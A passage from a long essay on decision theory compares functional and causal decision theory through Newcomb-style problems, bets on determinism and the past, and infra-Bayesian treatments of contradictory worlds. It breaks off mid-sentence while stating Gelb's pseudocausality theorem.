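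You are now awake, and thirty years have passed. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg, because people disposed to do so are far more likely to wake. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since the chance that you are awake is already 100% and cutting off your leg can't raise it.

Demski's comparison with a losing gambler doesn't apply here, because the people who have to cut off the leg have won their bet. Of 1,000 people disposed to cut it off, 999 wake up and then have to do it, so the case isn't a rare accident either. The person who wakes up and keeps her leg is the one the predictor misjudged. If the predictor never erred, she would be in a contradictory world, and it would be the best world in the problem, like the one where an agent sees that the large box is full and takes both boxes.

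An FDT agent can reply that she has had thirty years of life in exchange for a leg. Judged in advance, the disposition is worth having unless losing the leg would remove about 99.9% of the value of waking up. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, and many people think the traveller should pay the driver. But the traveller may also owe the driver gratitude, or have promised to pay. The sleeper has made no promise, and cutting off her leg helps nobody. If paying the driver seems right only because of the promise, the hitchhiker case does not support cutting off the leg.

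A reader of Schwarz's post proposed a case with much smaller stakes, which Schwarz restated. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if FDT had recommended keeping the money. Under FDT, Fred returns the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than getting only $10. But Fred has had the $20 since Monday, and many people will still think he should keep the money, even though no one is in danger.

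### Acts or policies

Both sides agree about what happens in these cases. Of the agents who face the bomb, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left die. Of all the agents who enter the problem, nearly everyone who would take Left saves $100. Bentham's Bulldog grants that it is better to be someone who wouldn't give in to blackmail, if a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would. On his view, a predictor of this kind rewards people for being irrational, and their winnings don't show that they chose well.

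The disagreement is about what a theory of rational choice should judge. MacAskill separates the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should follow in deciding. In chess, for example, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules, and judging each by its own effects. It may then be right to be the sort of person who refuses blackmailers, even though the right act for that person, once blackmailed, is to pay.

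Demski thinks these levels should fit together, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy selects the best acts. He points out that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill finds this no more troubling than the case of a utilitarian who does more good by keeping promises and being kind than by calculating the effects of every act.

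It seems that a rational agent should never knowingly make things worse for herself, and that a correct theory should never advise her to become someone who violates it. Bomb shows that no theory can meet both conditions, so each side has to give one up. If a theory recommends Right to the agent who sees the bomb, it must also advise anyone the predictor has not yet examined to become the kind of person who would take Left.

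## Whether every choice in a deterministic world supposes something impossible

One complaint against FDT, which applies even when the predictor never errs, is that an FDT agent bases its choice on worlds that cannot be real. Soares replies, in the exchange that MIRI published, that every decision theory does this. A deterministic agent considers several acts but will perform only one. The others are inconsistent with a full enough description of the world, so the theories differ only in which impossible worlds their agents imagine.

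Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to CDT and FDT. A CDT agent imagines that the predictor was wrong about it, and an FDT agent imagines having seen something else. In their words, "both hypotheticals contain impossibilities," because neither agent ever ends up in the world it imagines.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a parallel argument about control, in reply to critics who object that nobody can control the output of a mathematical function because that output is fixed. A deterministic agent can perform only one physical act, they argue, so in the same strict sense it can't control its act either. Defenders of CDT say that such an agent still does well to imagine performing different acts and pick the best, and defenders of FDT say the same about imagining different outputs. Any principled objection to one kind of control is therefore also an objection to the other.

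### Does CDT need an impossible proposition?

Schwarz denies that the two theories are alike in this way. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's charge that causal decision theorists imagine a different physical act while leaving the output of the agent's decision function unchanged, and he asks who has ever proposed that. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function outputs one-boxing and that you then take one box, which is possible. He holds that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all formulated CDT without any impossible proposition, and thinks this is probably true of Pearl's version too.

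His reply relies on a reading Kocurek distinguished, in which "your decision function" means whichever function you happen to run. Even an agent that knows its own code can suppose that a hardware fault changed its act, or that somebody wrote different code for it.

Schwarz also sees problems for FDT that CDT does not have. Suppose FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent imagines that it outputs A in the first. Schwarz asks whether the agent may assume that the output in the second problem is still B′. If not, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. The agent presumably also remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that FDT does not output A in the first problem. The agent then gives probability 1 to the axioms but not to everything that follows from them, which violates the ordinary laws of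 probability.

### Inconsistent with the facts, or with logic

Let *H* be a complete description of the world at some past moment, *L* the laws of nature, and *A* an act that the agent won't perform. If the laws are deterministic, *H* and *L* together imply that *A* doesn't happen. But *A* is possible on its own, and it happens in worlds with a slightly different past or different laws. By contrast, a particular function would return its actual output whatever the past or the laws were.

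Soares's phrase "a sufficiently full formal specification" covers both cases, but it is too broad. If the specification may include everything that happens, then every false statement is inconsistent with it, even if some events happen by chance. For example, "the coin landed tails" is inconsistent with a full description of a world where the coin landed heads, but we don't need a theory of impossible suppositions to consider what would have happened if it had landed tails.

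So the defence conflates two kinds of inconsistency. Every act a deterministic agent rejects conflicts with the past and the laws, but it doesn't follow that every decision theory needs suppositions like FDT's. A CDT agent can give up some detail of the past or the laws and still be thinking about a possible world, whereas an FDT agent that is certain which function it runs can only give up a mathematical truth.

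The argument is stronger as a defence of contradictory worlds. An agent who takes only the empty box breaks the rule that the predictor never errs, but no law of logic. An unchosen act under determinism is contradictory in the same way, because both conflict with something the description holds fixed. Anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world considers unchosen acts, so a contradiction with the rules is not by itself a reason to refuse to think about a situation.

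Still, people who believe in determinism don't usually know *which* of their options the past and the laws exclude. An agent who sees the empty box and is certain that the predictor is perfect does know, because she can deduce that she will take both boxes.

### A bet on the past

Academic philosophers have argued about agents with this sort of knowledge for more than a decade, mostly without mentioning FDT. The difficulty arises because CDT holds fixed whatever the agent can't affect. Schwarz's post *Decision-making under determinism* explains that this seems to include both what your twin did yesterday and the laws of nature. But under determinism the past and the laws together determine your act, so you can't hold all of that fixed and still compare two acts. Pruss's *Causal decision theory and determinism* (2010) proposes that, ideally, one should compare the options' values given everything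 causally upstream of the choice. If determinism holds, at least one option has no such value, because it is incompatible with those upstream facts.

Arif Ahmed turned the difficulty into a bet. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must bet on a proposition P at one of two sets of odds. Kment keeps these stakes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where an agent who is certain that determinism is true chooses a bet by raising her arm or leaving it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that she would leave her arm down.

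| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Leave it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is about yesterday and the laws, so a CDT agent treats it as independent of her choice. If *p* is her probability for P, the expected winnings in dollars are:

$$\text{raise: } 10p-(1-p)=11p-1$$

$$\text{leave down: } p-10(1-p)=11p-10$$

Raising the arm is $9 better whatever *p* is, for the same reason that two-boxing is always $1,000 better in Newcomb's problem. But if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she leaves it down, P is true and she wins $1. CDT recommends raising it, a bet she is certain to lose, even though she knows all this beforehand.

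The mistake comes from the top left cell, where she raises her arm although the past and the laws made that impossible. A CDT agent counts the $10 in this contradictory world as a reason to raise it. Ahmed's bet therefore supports Soares's claim that CDT agents imagine the wrong impossibilities, at least if "impossible" means inconsistent with the past and the laws. An FDT agent should leave her arm down, because Yudkowsky and Soares want her to imagine a different output while respecting other constraints, including the laws of nature. The past in the world she imagines would have led to the act she imagines.

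In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about bets on the laws but not about bets on the past. He objects that if P is the proposition that the past is such as to cause you to lower your hand, then P implies that you will lower it, so P may not be outside your control. Kment would answer that it matters what a proposition is about. Under determinism, a proposition describing yesterday's state and the laws is equivalent to one describing tomorrow's state and the laws, but only the second is partly about things you can still affect.

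### Small miracles and a different past

To apply CDT, one has to decide what the world would be like if the agent acted otherwise. Lewis proposed in 1979 that the past would be the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws, would occur. Everything would then follow those laws again. If you hadn't raised your arm, a few neurons would have fired differently, but all of history before that would have been the same. Such a world is possible, though it doesn't have our laws.

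Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tests this with a choice between two bets. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that miracles never happen. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You should obviously take *a*. If you do, you win $10, but on Lewis's account there would have been a miracle if you had taken *b*, so you would have won $11. If you take *b*, you win $1, but there would have been a miracle if you had taken *a*, so you would have won nothing. Whichever bet you expect to take, *b* looks better, so CDT recommends *b*.

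The philosopher Cian Dorr keeps the laws the same and lets the past differ, perhaps only slightly, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. This gives the answer Ahmed wants in the bet about the arm, but Gallow can change his own bet to be about how the universe began. If *a* now pays $10 provided that the universe began in the state you are certain it began in, and *b* pays $11 provided that it didn't, the same reasoning leads to *b*.

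Gallow traces the trouble to four plausible claims that can't all be true in a deterministic world:

- If you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle.
- If you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state.
- If you had chosen differently, something true would have been false.
- If two things would have been the case, then so would whatever they jointly make necessary.

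The first two claims, combined using the fourth, imply that everything would have been just as it is, including your choice. Lewis gives up the first claim, Dorr the second, and Gallow the fourth. Giving up the third would mean that nothing depends on what you choose, so CDT would rate all options equally.

Gallow uses causal models in place of possible worlds. One variable stands for your bet, another for whether a miracle occurs, and a third for your winnings, which depend on the other two. Your choice has no causal influence on miracles, so changing your bet from *a* to *b* in the model leaves the miracle variable at "none". Bet *a* then wins $10 and *b* wins $1. A similar model with a variable for the initial state gives the right answer in the other bet. Gallow grants that one can write down a model in which anything causes anything, so he also supplies a theory of which models are correct.

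Gallow holds that if you had taken the other bet, the universe would have begun in the same state and no law would have been broken. Each of these counterfactuals is about something possible, but no possible world has that initial state, those laws and the other bet together. Soares could fairly say that this version of CDT combines incompatible things, although it never supposes a mathematical falsehood.

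### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but deny that all of them matter to a decision. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Williamson who thinks all counterpossibles are true.) They describe Simone, who can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks 99% likely. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet, so she can only lose $10 if she bets. Yet weighting the payoffs by their probabilities in the usual way values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 minus 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90.

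Under their theory, an agent leaves out any combination of an act and a state of the world that she knows would break the laws. For each act *A*, she sets aside the states that rule it out, adjusts her probabilities for the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and then calculates as a CDT agent would:

$$U_R(A)=\sum_i C(K_i\mid \neg D_A)\,u(o_{A,K_i})$$

Each *K* is a hypothesis about which outcome each act would bring about, and *C* gives Simone's probabilities. *D* with the subscript *A* is the claim that one of the hypotheses ruling out *A* is true, and *u* is the value of the outcome *o*. Betting is now worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. In Ahmed's bet, raising the arm is worth −$1 and leaving it down is worth $1.

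Someone who merely believes in determinism doesn't exclude any combinations, because she doesn't know which ones would break the laws. She chooses exactly as a CDT agent would, and takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. This seems the right way to treat Soares's general claim. All her options but one may be inconsistent with the facts, but she has no reason to ignore any of them until she knows which ones are.

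Some defenders of CDT reply that Ahmed's bets aren't real decisions. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that the agent can't consistently think that both acts are open to her, and Joyce that she could not have done better, since she could not have done otherwise. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

| | State 1 (rules out the first act) | State 2 (rules out the second) | State 3 (rules out the third) |
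|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Second act | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Third act | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Whichever state is actual, the agent can choose between two acts, so she surely faces a decision. Under CDT, an agent who thinks the first state likely enough would choose the first act, hoping for $100 that she can't get. If she leaves out the impossible combinations, the first act is worth nothing and the others are worth $10 each.

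Sandgren and Williamson don't settle whether an agent who is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws should still leave it out. If only certainty counts, a tiny loss of confidence can reverse the theory's advice, which is an old objection to treating perfect predictors as special. If high confidence is enough, any threshold looks arbitrary. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that the theory always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as its inventors intend.

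Applied to the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, the rule gives the opposite advice to Soares's. Suppose the laws guarantee the predictor's accuracy. An agent who sees an empty box then knows that taking only that box would break the laws. She leaves out the combination of an empty box and taking only that box, so the act has no value at all, and she takes both boxes. Soares wants her to take only the empty box *because* that combination can't occur. Both sides agree that it is impossible, but Sandgren and Williamson's agent responds by dropping the act, and Soares's by giving up what she has seen.

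Kment moves further from CDT. His agent holds fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws, and evaluates each act assuming it is compatible with all of them. She in effect follows EDT if she is certain that these facts determine her act, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. Otherwise she takes a weighted average of the two assessments.

In Ahmed's bet, Kment's agent leaves her arm down. In Newcomb's problem, she might take only one box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. If the weights are the same for both acts, one-boxing is better overall once EDT's assessment has a weight of just over 0.1%. A small suspicion that the past determines her choice could therefore be enough to make her take one box, which many causal decision theorists will find hard to accept.

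### Saying yes to physics and taking both boxes

Most causal decision theorists want two verdicts from a decision theory. The first is that if you are confident that a deterministic theory is true, care only about speaking the truth, and must say whether the theory is true, you should say yes. The second is that you should take both boxes when a problem has the structure of Newcomb's. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks whether any repair to causal decision theory can give both verdicts. He proves that no "suppositional" theory can, meaning a theory that scores an act by supposing it and averaging the values of the outcomes.

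Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates the proof with two bets. Let *D* be the deterministic theory and *H* a description of the past that covers exactly the cases in which, under *D*, you raise your hand. In the first bet, raising your hand wins a prize if *D* is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if *D* is false. In the second, you receive a large sum *m* if *H* is true, whatever you do, and not raising your hand earns a small extra sum *t*. Now write down the probabilities after supposing each act:

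| Supposing that you | *H* and *D* | *H* but not *D* | *D* but not *H* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise your hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| don't raise it | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because *H* and *D* together imply that you raise your hand, and *D* without *H* implies that you don't.

1. To prefer raising your hand in the first bet, you need *a* > *d* + *f*.
2. To prefer not raising it in the second, you need *m*(*a* + *b*) < *md* + *t*. For this to hold however small *t* is compared with *m*, *a* + *b* can't be greater than *d*.
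3. Then *a* is greater than *d*, and *d* is at least as great as *a*, which is a contradiction.

EDT escapes by recommending that you raise your hand in the second bet, the equivalent of taking one box.

The two zeros exclude contradictory worlds. If we replaced them with positive numbers and made the two rows identical, as though your choice affected neither the past nor the laws, both preferences would follow. But this would give weight to an impossible world, one where *H* and *D* are true and you don't raise your hand. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, consider impossible worlds as one way to stop CDT from telling people to deny a physical theory they believe. Schwarz may be right that the standard versions of CDT need no impossibilities, but a causal decision theorist who wants both of Elga's answers has a reason to allow some.

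Fusco offers another way to resist Elga's proof, which uses the same starting probabilities for both bets. In theories of deliberation that go back to Brian Skyrms, an agent's probabilities for her own acts change as she deliberates, and so do her beliefs about what a predictor has forecast. The prizes affect how she deliberates, so she may start with the same beliefs in both bets and reach different ones by the time she acts.

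In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. If you start 75% confident that she forecast Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. You lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and you stay. In a second problem, you have $20 in the bank if the predictor forecast Hoboken, and there is another $5 in Secaucus whatever she forecast. Starting from the same beliefs, you lean towards going, because it gets you an extra $5 either way, and you go.

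If you face both problems at once, you can't end up with two sets of beliefs. Fusco points out that the prizes then add up. Staying pays $30 if the predictor forecast Hoboken and nothing otherwise, while going pays $25 or $20. Going no longer pays more in both cases, so CDT doesn't require it. The same can happen when Elga's two bets are combined, and a causal decision theorist can then choose either act without contradicting her view about Newcomb's problem.

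### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

Fusco's reply requires a deliberating agent to assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Several philosophers have denied that she can. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's options, since she decides which one to take. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Haim Gaifman reached a similar conclusion in 1999 by comparing decisions with the liar paradox. If someone offers a large bonus for choosing irrationally, the irrational choice becomes rational and no longer earns the bonus. He concluded that an agent's reasons for a choice must not depend on a verdict about that choice.

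One argument for this view concerns betting. We often measure how strongly somebody believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. But if you offer me good odds that I will raise my hand, I can take the bet and raise it. My willingness to bet then shows what I have decided to do, not what I believed before I decided. Another argument, from Levi, is that if I am already certain that I won't take an option, I no longer regard it as open, so there is no point in asking whether I should take it.

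Other philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, think that agents can predict their own choices while they deliberate. A smoker wondering whether to have another cigarette may know that she probably will. The betting argument doesn't refute this, because betting odds only measure belief, and the measurement can fail even when the belief exists. The example is a weaker objection to Levi, because the smoker is confident but not certain, and only certainty would close an option.

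If Spohn, Levi and Gaifman are right, Soares's general claim is much weaker. Even if only one of the agent's acts is consistent with the full facts, she has no belief about which one it is while she deliberates. None of her options contradicts what she believes, so she can consider each without supposing anything she takes to be impossible. A program that follows the chicken rule is in a similar position, since it can't prove, in a sound system, that it won't take any given action.

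The view also works well for the original Newcomb problem, where an agent may be certain that her choice and the prediction match without knowing what either is. But if she is certain both that the predictor is perfect and that the box in front of her is empty, she can deduce that she will take both boxes. On Levi's view, taking only the empty box is then not an option for her, so she has nothing to decide. To treat both acts as open, she has to doubt the predictor or what she sees, and then the situation no longer contradicts her beliefs. However, this limits only what she can believe while she is deciding, and a predictor that reads her code can still act on what she would do at an empty box.

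## Contradictions as lost probability in a learning agent

An agent that cannot predict its own choice cannot have an exact model of a predictor that does. If it had one, it could look up the forecast and do the opposite. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, made this point in an interview about *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice she developed with Alexander Appel (Filan 2021). According to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory leads naturally to an implementation of UDT. Infra-Bayesianism gives contradictions a numerical value, so an agent can include them in its calculations.

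### Preparing for the worst

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen, and it updates its confidence in them as it sees evidence. This can go badly if the truth is not on the list. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent has considered only 00, 01 and 10. If the world is really 11, the agent sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain that the second is 0. Kosoy argues that every real agent is in this position because it can only work with hypotheses that are simpler to compute than it is. A Bayesian agent is therefore in effect certain that the world is that simple, which is false if the world contains a predictor that simulates the agent.

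An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every second bit is 0. Its hypothesis contains every distribution in which this is true, including ones that no computer could calculate. Averaging these distributions would give definite probabilities for the other bits, about which the agent knows nothing.

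The agent scores each policy by its expected result in the worst environment the hypothesis allows, and chooses the policy with the best score:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{E}[U;\pi,e]$$

Here π is a policy, *e* is one of the possible environments *E*, and *U* is the agent's reward. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 45%. A $4 ticket that pays $10 if it rains could lose as much as $1 on average, so the agent doesn't buy it. A $5 ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry gains at least 50 cents on average, so the agent buys it.

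Readers worried that such an agent would spend its life preparing for disasters. Appel replied that it also assigns ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95% to a normal gambling game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including a meteor strike. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the agent dies whatever it does, so the hypothesis lowers every option's score equally and doesn't affect the choice.

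### Learning something without giving up the plan

Soares's correspondent had asked why someone should keep following an earlier policy after receiving news. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that learns from news and still follows a policy chosen beforehand. They posted their theory in August 2020, with Appel writing as Diffractor (adamShimi 2021, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*). Their opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa), shows what the agent has to remember.

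A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Saying "tails" after tails helps in one environment and does no harm in the other, so the agent plans to do that. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, the two answers look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Before the toss, however, always saying "tails" was the better plan, because it guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

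The agent therefore records what its policy would have earned on tails, which contributes 0.5 to its average in the copy environment and 0.25 in the other. When it adds these amounts to what it can still earn, "tails" has the higher total, as it did before the toss. Kosoy and Appel designed the record to have this effect, so it isn't a new reason to follow the plan, but it shows that an agent can learn from an observation and still act as UDT recommends.

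### Nirvana

Predictors cause another difficulty because the environments in this theory react to what the agent does, while a predictor reacts to the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never occur. To solve this, Kosoy and Appel include a separate environment for each policy the predictor might have forecast. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. If it does something the forecast policy would not do, it enters *Nirvana*, a state of very high or infinite reward.

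In Newcomb's problem, this changes two of the four possible results:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the large box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst result would be $0 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so an agent that chooses by the worst result would take both boxes.

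No agent is supposed to reach Nirvana. The reward exists only to make contradictory worlds so attractive that a pessimist, who expects the worst case, ignores them. Appel noted that an optimist would need the opposite rule, under which agents go to hell if they falsify a forecast.

The size of the reward for falsifying a forecast matters when the agent might not get to falsify it. In *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (2020), Nirvana is an observation that counts as infinite reward and ends the history. Even a tiny chance of reaching it makes an environment infinitely good, so the worst case never includes a forecast the agent has any chance of falsifying. If Nirvana is worth only the highest ordinary reward, the chance has to be large enough to rule the forecast out as the worst case. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and an agent gets 0.9 when the predictor forecasts it correctly. If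 the forecast is false, the agent gets 1 if it gets to falsify the forecast and 0.5 if it doesn't. The false forecast is the worse case unless the chance of getting to falsify it is at least 80%.

Infinite reward also has drawbacks. If any of the agent's hypotheses offers a chance of infinite reward, that hypothesis outweighs all the others, however unlikely it is. The infinite version also fails for agents that choose at random, so Kosoy and Appel required deterministic policies. Appel later preferred the finite version.

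He also stopped thinking of Nirvana as a "weird hack that happens to work", because he found that it follows from the mathematics of worst cases. If a situation is impossible, its set of possible outcomes is empty. No outcome can lower the worst case, so the score is the highest the scale allows. This is an instance of vacuous truth, in which any claim about every member of an empty set is true. It also explains why Nirvana resembles the chicken rule.

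### Choosing an action because it is unlikely

The chicken rule applies only to actions the agent can prove it won't take, but the finite version of Nirvana can also favour actions that are merely improbable. Appel discovered this by returning to an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, unless a ray has struck, in which case both are worth 0.

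Suppose the agent has a single distribution, which gives a 99.9% probability that it goes left undamaged and a 0.1% probability that a ray makes it go right. When it considers an action, it assigns the maximum reward, 1, to the probability that it does anything else. Going left scores 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.4006. Going right scores 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1, or 0.999. The agent therefore goes right. That happens to be the better path, but the agent would have chosen it even if it had been terrible. Appel remarked that nobody wants an agent to launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't.

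Appel's remedy is to make the agent deeply uncertain about its own choice, with a separate distribution for each action it might intend. Suppose that under the second distribution, the agent goes right undamaged with probability 99.9% and left because of a ray with probability 0.1%. The worst case for going left is still 0.4006. The worst case for going right is now 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.5005, so the agent goes right because the path is better. Spohn and Levi had denied that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own options. Appel's example shows what can go wrong when an agent assigns a single probability to each option.

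### Probability that disappears

Kosoy and Appel now recommend a newer introduction, Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which does not use Nirvana. Its fifth part, published in December 2025, is *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*.

Gelb measures results as losses, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. In place of probability distributions she uses *contributions*, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. For a contribution θ, the expected loss is

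$$E_\theta[L]=\sum_x\theta(x)\,L(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sum_x\theta(x)\le 1.$$

The agent scores each policy by the largest expected loss among the contributions it considers possible, and picks the policy with the lowest score. Since missing probability adds no loss, a contradiction counts the same as the best possible outcome. This gives the same scores as finite Nirvana, but the model has no Nirvana state for the agent to enter.

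A round of one of these problems works as follows:

1. The predictor has forecast some policy, and the agent has no idea which.
2. The predictor acts on this forecast according to the rules of the problem.
3. If the agent acts as the forecast policy would, the branch keeps its probability. If it acts differently, the branch gets probability zero.
4. When the round ends, another begins with a new forecast.

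In Newcomb's problem, winning $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0 and winning $1,000 as a loss of 1. If the agent takes one box, its loss is 0 whether the forecast is correct or false, because a false forecast leads to a contradiction, which also counts as a loss of 0. If it takes both boxes, a correct forecast gives it a loss of 1. The agent therefore takes one box, however many rounds it plays.

In XOR blackmail, only part of the probability disappears. Termites count as a loss of 1 and a $1,000 payment as a loss of 0.001. As before, the house has termites with probability 1%.

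| | Predictor forecast paying | Predictor forecast refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0, and 0.01 disappears = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Agent would refuse | 0.99 disappears, and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the predictor forecast that the agent would pay, but the agent would refuse. Whenever the house is sound, the letter arrives and the agent refuses, which eliminates that 99% of the probability. In the remaining 1% there are termites and no letter, so the agent cannot falsify the forecast and suffers the full loss. Refusing has a smaller worst-case loss than paying, and both worst-case losses match the average losses from the ordinary solution. In counterfactual mugging the agent pays, because the worst-case loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing.

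### An empty box and a full one

In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, Gelb's agent finds the best policy, taking one box when it sees the large box empty and both when it sees the box full. The loss is 0 for a payoff of $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and 1 for $1,000.

Suppose an agent takes only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, it left the large box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, which falsifies the forecast, and the branch disappears. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take one box either way, it filled the large box. The agent then takes both, and that branch disappears too. Only the correct forecast remains, under which the agent wins $1,001,000, so its worst-case loss is 0. The worst-case loss is 0.001 for an agent who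 would take one box whatever it saw, and 1 for any agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty.

This expresses Soares's idea in arithmetic. The disposition to take only the empty box helps because it removes the environment in which the box is empty, and a correctly forecast agent never has to act on that disposition.

The method fails in the full-box version, where the relevant forecast is about a full box. Winning $1,000,000 now counts as a loss of 0, winning $1,000 as a loss of 0.999, and winning nothing as a loss of 1. A dash marks a branch that disappears and adds no loss.

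| Agent takes | Forecast: one on full (box is full) | Forecast: both on full, one on empty (box is empty) | Forecast: both on full, both on empty (box is empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one on full, one on empty | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| one on full, both on empty | 0 | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| both on full, one on empty | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| both on full, both on empty | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |

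The agent learns to take both boxes when the large one is empty, but has no preference when it is full. Yet in the actual problem, taking only the large box when the agent sees that it is full earns $1,000,000.

In the second row, the worst case is that the predictor wrongly forecast that this agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one. The box is then empty and the agent takes both, just as the forecast policy would. The forecast is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it can't falsify the forecast.

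A perfect predictor could not have made that forecast, so this world is contradictory too. Gelb's model removes a world only if the agent *does* something that conflicts with the forecast, so it misses the conflict between the forecast and what the agent *would* do. Fourny's perfect-prediction equilibrium, by contrast, can handle the full-box version but not the empty-box one.

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves at least a very large class of such problems. The full-box version with a perfect predictor falls outside that class.

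### Pseudocausality

Gelb describes the class with a condition called *pseudocausality*. Take a best policy, π\*, and any other policy, π. List everything that can happen to an agent who follows π. If π\* would have prescribed the same actions in all of those cases, then π has to be just as good as π\*. In symbols, with ν for the problem, ν^π for the probabilities of the outcomes when the agent follows π, and *C* for the outcomes compatible with π\*:

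$$\text{if}\quad \operatorname{supp}(\nu^{\pi})\subseteq C_{\pi^*},\quad\text{then }\pi\text{ is optimal for }\nu.$$

A problem satisfies pseudocausality if at least one best policy passes this test against every other policy. The condition fails if a bad policy differs from the best one only at observations that never occur under the bad policy.

The full-box version has two best policies, since an agent who would take one box on seeing it full never sees an empty box, but neither policy passes. "Always take one box" fails against "take both on full and one on empty". An agent with the latter policy sees an empty box, takes it and wins nothing. "Always take one box" prescribes the same act there, yet it earns $1,000,000. The other best policy, "one on full and both on empty", fails in the same way against "always take both".

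The condition holds in the empty-box version. Every agent who would take both boxes on seeing an empty one does see an empty one, and then acts differently from the best policy. The only other rival always takes one box, so it sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 that the best policy would take. The condition also holds in XOR blackmail, because an agent who would pay usually gets the letter and pays.

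Gelb's theorem concerns an agent that plays such a problem over and over. Let γ, a number below 1, set how much weight the agent gives to later rounds, with values near 1 for a patient agent. Write *M* for the agent's model, including all the false forecasts, and ν for the actual problem. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then

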